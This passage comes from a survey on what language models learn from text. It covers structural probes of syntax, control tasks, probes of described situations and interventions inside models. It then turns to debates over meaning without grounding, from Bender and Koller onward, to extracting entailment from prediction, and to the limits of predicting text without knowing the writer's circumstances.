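where $d$ counts the numbers in one input-output pair and $s$ measures the complexity of the collection of tasks. The terms represent the costs of having seen too few tasks, too few examples of each, and too few examples in the prompt. If the new task comes from a different distribution, the bound gains a term proportional to the distance between the two distributions.

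The two objectives have upper bounds of the same order, but they may still perform differently. The bounds are also very loose. With 20 input numbers and one output, $d$ is 21, and halving the term for the prompt would take about 2 million times as many examples. Yet 20 noise-free examples are enough to solve a linear regression of that size exactly.

Such bounds could easily obscure a difference on short prompts. The causal objective trains the model on contexts of every length, including short ones, where the prior over tasks matters most. The masked objective always leaves $N-1$ examples visible, which makes mode blindness more likely if those examples nearly identify the task.

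In the experiments, a masked model and a GPT-2-style causal model learned four kinds of function from examples: linear functions, linear functions with noise added at test time, decision trees and small neural networks. The two models had similar errors on all four. On noise-free linear functions, both closely matched ordinary least squares once the prompt held more than 20 examples. These are good results for masked training, but the task is simpler than learning from text. Each token in the masked model was a complete input-output pair, so the model did not have to infer where each example ended.

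## Natural text: what can be read out, and whether it is meaning

Since nobody knows the true posterior for natural text, researchers who probe models on it use substitutes, such as the word pairs and fitted topic models of earlier sections, or human annotations. For example, they can train a probe to recover the grammatical structure that linguists have marked in a sentence. Agreement with these annotations is weaker evidence than agreement with a known posterior, because the annotations follow one theory of grammar and record a single answer even where a reader would hesitate between two.

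### Syntax trees as distances

Dependency grammar describes a sentence as a tree that links each word to the word it depends on. In "The chef who ran to the store was out of food", "chef" is linked directly to "was", while "store" is four links away from "was" even though the two words are adjacent. The blog post *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* explains why such trees should matter for prediction. The sentence contains the words "the store was out of food", but the chef is the one who has run out, so the next sentence is more likely to describe the chef stocking up than going on to another store.

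Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, tested whether BERT's vectors contain these trees. If $h_i$ is the vector for word $i$, and $d(i,j)$ is the number of links between words $i$ and $j$, they looked for a single matrix $B$ such that

$$\lVert B(h_i-h_j)\rVert^2\approx d(i,j)$$

for every pair of words in every sentence. They fitted $B$ on sentences that people had already parsed. Connecting the words of a new sentence so that the total distance is as short as possible then gives the predicted tree.

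Squaring the distance makes an exact match possible. If every link in a tree has a length of 1 and its own direction, at right angles to all the others, the four links from "store" to "was" add up to a vector of length 2, whose square is 4, the number of links. Unsquared distances can't represent even a word with three neighbours. Two neighbours that are one unit from the word and two units from each other must lie on opposite sides of it, which leaves nowhere to put the third.

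Hewitt and Manning found suitable matrices for BERT and for ELMo, an older model that combines next-word and previous-word prediction. They found none for their baselines, which included vectors computed from each word in isolation. The trees contain errors a parser would not make, such as attaching "the" to a verb. But in the blog post's examples, a verb stayed close to its subject even when several other nouns came between them.

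A distance can show that two words are related but not how, so the probe can't distinguish a verb's subject from its object. *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (2024) adds the direction of $h_i-h_j$ to the probe, which recovers the type of relation much better than distance alone.

*Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) tests whether structural probes find abstract syntax or depend on simpler cues. On controlled sentences, the probes tend to link words that are close together. They also do worse on deeply nested structures, but the predictability of individual words makes little difference. The bias towards nearby words is easy to miss in ordinary text, where many grammatical links do join neighbouring words.

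### What a control task controls for

A probe can also succeed by learning the task itself. Most English words usually appear as only one part of speech, so a probe that could identify each word from its vector could memorise that word's usual part of speech during training and do well at tagging without using the network's analysis of the sentence.

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured how well a probe can memorise arbitrary labels for words. For the part-of-speech control task, they randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 labels and kept it fixed, so "race" might always count as an adverb. A probe can learn these labels only by identifying the word and memorising its label. For the dependency control task, they randomly assigned each word one of three rules, which linked it to itself, to the first word of the sentence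 or to the last. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

The table shows the percentage accuracy of probes on ELMo's first layer. The simplest probe for dependency links was bilinear, meaning it scores each pair of words with one matrix.

| Probe | Part of speech | Control | Dependency link | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear or bilinear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 89.0 | 82.4 |
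| One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 92.3 | 93.0 |
| One hidden layer, restricted | 97.2 | 80.6 | 90.5 | 84.3 |

On parts of speech, the linear probe and the probe with a hidden layer were almost equally accurate, but the linear probe's selectivity was 26.0 points and the other's was 4.5. On dependency links, the probe with a hidden layer learned the arbitrary rules slightly better than the real grammar. It was more accurate than the bilinear probe, but this is therefore poor evidence that ELMo encodes syntax the bilinear probe missed. Restricting the probe, by reducing its 1,000 hidden units to 10 in one task and penalising large weights in the other, made it more selective with little loss of accuracy. Dropout, the most common way to restrict such probes, didn't consistently make them more selective.

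Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. A linear probe was more accurate on ELMo's first layer (97.2%) than on its second (96.6%), but control accuracy fell from 71.2% to 65.2%, so the second layer had higher selectivity. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which could explain its small lead in accuracy.

A high control score shows only that a probe could have memorised the answers. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) also objects that a control task always gives a word the same label, even a word like "love" that can be a noun or a verb. A probe therefore does best on the control by memorising labels, so the comparison doesn't show how easily it could learn a rule that depends on context.

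Even a vector that merely copied the sentence would contain all the information about its grammar, so it is more useful to measure how easily a probe can extract that information, though the result depends on which probes one allows.

Researchers still use control tasks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, treats high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes the property. That conclusion is too strong if the probe can use a cue other than word identity. For example, a structural probe could be highly selective and still depend partly on how close two words are in the sentence.

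Many newer probes use a difference of averages instead of a trained classifier. Researchers average the vectors of texts with a property, subtract the average for texts without it, and score new texts along the resulting direction. The direction can't memorise the test texts because it is computed from other texts. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) therefore uses two controls for such probes, random labels and random directions, and finds that they differ more in the spread of their scores than in the average. The spread matters because, if random directions score 0.50 on average, a probe's score of 0.60 stands out when their standard deviation is 0.02 but not when it is 0.10.

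### The situation a text describes

*Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (Li, Nye and Andreas, 2021) goes beyond syntax and looks for representations of the situation a text describes, including facts the text never mentions. For example, if a chest contains only a key and someone picks up the key, the chest is now empty. A writer who knows this won't have someone then take an apple out of the chest.

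An information state, an idea borrowed from linguistics, is the set of all situations compatible with what the text has described so far. A statement such as "the chest is empty" is true if it holds in all of them, false if it holds in none, and otherwise unknown. An information state records which situations have a posterior probability above zero, but not how probable each one is.

The models were T5 and BART, which learn by restoring damaged text and whose encoders read the whole input in both directions. Each text in the Alchemy dataset listed the contents of several beakers, then gave human-written instructions to pour, mix or drain them. The other dataset, TextWorld, consisted of generated text adventures in which a player explores rooms and handles objects. In most experiments, the researchers trained the models further on these texts, froze their weights and fitted a linear probe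 to predict the truth of statements about the final situation.

The table gives the percentage of cases in which the probe on T5 judged every relevant statement correctly, either about one beaker, object or pair of objects, or about the whole situation. The two rows without pretraining show the best result from several model designs.

| Source of the answer | Alchemy, one beaker | TextWorld, one object or pair | TextWorld, whole situation |
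|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained and trained further | 75.5 | 96.9 | 53.8 |
| Pretrained only | 74.1 | 94.3 | 38.9 |
| Trained only on these texts | 62.8 | 81.2 | 14.4 |
| Random weights | 64.9 | 74.5 | 11.3 |
| Assuming nothing changed | 62.7 | 74.1 | 9.7 |
| Most common final state | 32.4 | 81.8 | 1.8 |

Most of the ability in Alchemy came from pretraining on general text. The probe classified 75.5% of beakers correctly, but a rule that ignores the instructions and assumes no beaker changes would get 62.7% right. The probe's score therefore implies only that it was right about at least a third of the beakers that did change. It got every beaker in a situation right 14.3% of the time.

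The probe for a beaker used only the vectors at the words that first described it. Those words come before the instructions, so their vectors can reflect the beaker being drained later only because the encoder reads in both directions. In a causal model, later text can't change the vectors at earlier words, so a probe for the updated contents would have to use the vectors at later words.

In Alchemy, the information about each beaker was quite local. Probing the description of a different beaker worked hardly better than guessing the most common state. In TextWorld, a probe could judge statements about one object from mentions of another and lose only one to three points. How far the models organised a situation by object therefore depended on the kind of text.

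### Information that the network uses

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether BERT uses the information that a probe can read from its representations. They removed information about grammatical and other properties and measured how much BERT's word predictions changed. How accurately a probe could read a property did not correlate with how important that property was for prediction.

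The two can come apart because a probe can also read directions that the output ignores, and removing information from those costs nothing.

If removal deletes only what a linear probe can find, the network may still use the same information in another form. Deleting one property can also damage others. For example, a hidden word's part of speech is closely connected with which word it is, so some of the loss after removing part of speech may not come from losing grammatical information.

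Li and colleagues replaced information instead of removing it. They wrote two versions of a text that started with the same beakers, but one ended by draining the first beaker and the other by draining the second. Then they took T5's vectors for the first version and replaced those for the description of the second beaker with the corresponding vectors from the other version. Theresulting combination, which no text had produced, should represent a situation where both beakers are empty.

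Of the instructions that T5 generated from the combined vectors, 75.4% were possible with both beakers empty, compared with 37.9% and 29.1% for the two original versions. BART showed a similar increase. This is better evidence than the probe's accuracy because combining the vectors changed the models' output as expected. But the test used computer-generated instructions, and it did not establish whether errors in the represented situation cause the models' ordinary mistakes.

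In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) intervened on a much larger causal model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, they found internal features for Texas, which the prompt did not mention. Replacing these with features for California changed the answer from Austin to Sacramento. When the model wrote a rhyming couplet, features for a possible last word of the second line became active before it began that line. Suppressing the planned word "rabbit" made the model write a different line ending in "habit".

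The couplet is close to an example of intent, since people who write in rhyme often choose the last word of a line before the rest. Representing that choice would help a model predict their next word. However, the researchers traced these steps in a simplified substitute for the network, and report that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### An octopus that reads messages

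Bender and Koller argue in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) that no system can learn meaning from form alone, where form is the observable side of language, such as marks on a page. They define meaning as the relation between expressions and communicative intents, which are what speakers want to convey or achieve and concern something outside language. Training text contains the expressions but not the intents, so they conclude that a model trained only on text has nothing from which to learn the relation.

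In their best-known illustration, two people stranded on separate islands exchange messages through an undersea cable. A clever octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it learns the patterns in the messages well enough to cut the cable and impersonate one of the people. It can manage small talk, and when the other person describes a home-made coconut catapult, an encouraging reply may be enough. But when that person is facing a bear and asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, the octopus can't help because it doesn't know what the words refer to.

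Today's language models can usually give advice about bears and sticks. This doesn't refute the argument, because the models learned from a vast number of people who wrote about such things, while the octopus had only two people to learn from. Their success shows that fluent, useful answers are a poor test of whether a system has meaning in Bender and Koller's sense.

In the cooking and chemistry corpus, if we swap "pan" with "acid" and "cooking" with "chemistry" throughout the table of word probabilities, the table doesn't change. A model could learn that there are two topics, which words favour each, and how to update its posterior after every word, but nothing in the corpus would connect one topic with kitchens and the other with laboratories.

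A probe doesn't close this gap. In the Alchemy experiment, the researchers supplied the correct contents of each beaker when they trained the probe, and they knew what a beaker was. The experiment shows that the network's vectors vary with the described situation. Li and colleagues therefore claim that the models represent meaning only in a narrow sense.

### Meaning as a role among other expressions

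Piantadosi and Hill reply in *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022) that there is more to meaning than reference. The word "unicorn" has a meaning although it refers to nothing. They favour conceptual role theory, which holds that a concept's meaning comes from its relations to other concepts. Part of the meaning of "queen", for example, comes from its relations to "king", "woman" and "reign". On this view, a language model can have part of the meaning of its words if its internal states stand in the right relations to one another. Piantadosi and Hill add that we have to examine those states to find out whether they do, because we can't tell from the training data or the objective.

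That last point bears directly on Bender and Koller's argument, which is based on what the training data leave out, and it makes the evidence from probes and interventions relevant. If changing "Texas" to "California" inside a network changes its output from "Austin" to "Sacramento", the network's states are related in some of the ways those names are related for people.

The more distinctive the relations between words are, the more they narrow down which word is which. In the cooking and chemistry corpus, exchanging the two topics leaves every relation intact, so the topics have the same role. With a larger vocabulary, "pan" would also occur near "handle" and "stove", and "acid" near "corrosive", which would remove the symmetry. An outsider could then work out which word was which, but only by using some knowledge of kitchens. The two sides could therefore agree on everything a model had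 learned from text and still disagree about whether it amounted to meaning, because only Bender and Koller's definition, and not conceptual role theory, requires the connection to the world.

### Equality and entailment from text alone

Some semantic relations hold between expressions and can be studied without settling that dispute. Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, asked whether a learner could discover which expressions have the same value. The learner can consult assertions, which are statements that two expressions are equal in a given context, like the checks programmers write into their code. It succeeds if it gives two expressions the same representation exactly when they always have the same value.

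This is possible if the value of an expression never depends on its context. The learner can go through all expressions in a fixed order and represent each one by the first expression that equals it. For example, it might represent both "2 + 3" and "4 + 1" as "5" without knowing what a number is.

The method fails when an expression's value depends on its context. Suppose two expressions have the same value whenever a variable $n$ is below some very large number, and different values otherwise. A learner that must stop after finitely many checks may never try a context where they differ. Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues prove that for some classes of languages no algorithm can solve the problem in general.

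The proof requires the learner to be right about every expression in every language of the class, which a person couldn't manage from finitely many observations either. The result rules out a guarantee that assertions reveal full meaning in context-dependent languages, but it doesn't rule out a learner that is usually right about the expressions people use.

Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022) reached a more optimistic conclusion in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*. One sentence entails another if the second is true in every situation where the first is true. "Ann bought a cat" entails "Ann bought an animal", but not vice versa. Their proof assumes that speakers are truthful and prefer sentences that are informative and easy to produce, so they tend to avoid redundancy.

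Suppose a speaker has written sentence $x$ and considers adding $y$. If $x$ entails $y$, the addition provides no information, and its probability relative to stopping depends only on the cost of $y$. Repeating $y$ immediately after itself provides no information either. With $\$$ marking the end of the text, this gives

$$\frac{p(xy)}{p(x\$)}=\frac{p(yy)}{p(y\$)}$$

All four quantities in this equation are probabilities of texts, so we can get them from a perfect causal model. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen prove that, under their assumptions about speakers, we can identify entailment by checking whether the equation holds.

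Suppose speakers add a redundant sentence 2% as often as they stop. "Ann bought an animal" is redundant both after "Ann bought a cat" and after itself, so they add it at this rate in both cases, and the test finds entailment. "Ann bought a cat", however, adds information after "Ann bought an animal". Suppose the animal is a cat in a quarter of cases, and in those cases the new information makes speakers 16 times as likely to add the sentence as a redundant one. If they stop equally often whatever the animal, they add it 32% as often as they stop when the animal is a cat, and never otherwise. The overall rate is 8% rather than 2%, so the test correctly finds no entailment.

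Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen also recovered entailment from the predictions of a model trained on artificial text from such speakers. This is harder with natural text because people rarely write the same sentence twice in a row. A model therefore has little training data for estimating $p(yy)$, and an error in that estimate adds almost nothing to its average loss.

In *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* (2024), Merrill, Wu and colleagues tried a similar test on trained language models and natural sentences. Across many datasets and models, the test predicted entailment well above chance, although far from perfectly, but in the opposite direction to the theory. If speakers avoid redundancy, a sentence should be less likely to follow one that entails it. The models tended to give such sentences higher scores instead.

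The researchers traced the reversal to the assumption about speakers. People often write things that the preceding text already implies, for example when they explain a point or draw a conclusion. The models had apparently learned something about how entailment affects real writing, and the original theory had described those effects wrongly. The study supports the general claim that word prediction picks up semantic relations, but refutes the theory's account of how those relations show up in text. Because the score depends on writers' habits, it also can't by itself separate logic from those habits.

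### A sentence as the set of its possible futures

In *Meaning Representations from Trajectories in Autoregressive Models* (2024), Liu, Trager and colleagues represent a text's meaning as the probability distribution over its possible continuations. To compare two sentences, they sample continuations of both from a causal model and calculate how probable each continuation is after each sentence. The sentences are similar in meaning if they make the same continuations probable.

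This resembles Shalizi and Crutchfield's causal states, which group all histories that have the same distribution over futures. It also avoids the question of what a network stores, because two networks with the same predictions assign the same meanings. BERT doesn't directly provide such a representation, because its predictions don't necessarily define a single distribution over longer continuations.

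Distributions can capture asymmetric relations, which the angle between two vectors can't because it is the same in both directions. One text has a narrower range of continuations than another if nearly everything that could follow it could also follow the other, but not the reverse. Liu, Trager and colleagues used such comparisons to find the direction of entailment and to identify the more general of two words. Their similarity scores also agreed with human judgements better than those of other methods that use no prompts or additional training.

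The definition includes more than most people would call meaning. A formal sentence and a slangy one can describe the same event but lead to different continuations because the style is likely to persist. The definition also misses some differences in meaning. In the cooking and chemistry corpus, "pan" and "pan salt" have exactly the same continuations, so they would count as synonyms even though only one mentions salt. In general, a difference between two texts counts only if it affects what people write next.

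### Circumstances that the text does not record

What people write also depends on things they leave out, such as where they are, what they want and whether they believe what they are writing. *The Need for an External Observer* (Corielli, 2026) examines what happens when a model has to predict text without this information. A mathematical companion to *When Is Next-Token Prediction Useful?* (Corielli, 2026), it uses that paper's distinction between three distributions. The first is the full distribution of the next token, which depends on the text so far and on the writer's circumstances $z$. The second is the text-only distribution, which averages the full distribution over $z$, weighted by the posterior of $z$ given the text so far. The third is the distribution a trained model produces. Better training can bring the model's distribution closer to the text-only distribution, but not to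 the full one. The text so far is sufficient for predicting the next token only if also knowing $z$ would not change the prediction.

Corielli illustrates the gap with a source that has two hidden regimes. In one, zeros and ones strictly alternate, and in the other, each digit is a fair coin flip. In a simplified version, the two regimes are equally likely and never change. After five alternations in a row, the odds in favour of the alternating regime are 32 to 1, so a perfect text-only predictor gives another alternation a probability of 98.5%. If the digits come from the coin, the correct probability is 50%.

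Corielli calls this "false authority" because the predictor is highly confident about a random event even though its calculation is correct. Its confidence is right on average, since 32 of every 33 sequences that begin this way come from the alternating regime. Someone who knew the regime would have an average uncertainty of 0.03 bits about the next digit, compared with the predictor's 0.11 bits. A perfect predictor that averages over circumstances is therefore less certain overall than someone who knows them, but too certain when the text happens to be misleading.

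Making a model's output more random doesn't solve the problem. Raising the sampling temperature to 2, which flattens the probabilities, would reduce the probability of another alternation to 89%. But it would also raise the chance of a wrong digit in the alternating regime from 1.5% to 11%, and the model would have no more information about the regime than before.

Outside evidence helps if it is reliable enough. Suppose a signal reports which regime is active and is right with probability $\gamma$. Corielli proves that a report of "coin" makes the coin the more likely explanation only if $\gamma$ is greater than the posterior probability of the alternating regime, which here is 97%. After such a report, the probability of the alternating regime is still 63% if $\gamma$ is 95%, but falls to 24% if $\gamma$ is 99%. The signal helps only if the model has also learned what it means.

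The regime in this example leaves traces that would eventually identify it in a longer sequence, but some circumstances leave none. Suppose some people write "The meeting went well" because they believe it, others write it to reassure a colleague, and the two groups' writing is otherwise the same. However much of a writer's text a model reads, the probability that the writer is sincere stays at its prior value. A model can't learn that prior from the corpus either, because any proportion of sincere writers would have produced the same sentences and given every model the same loss.
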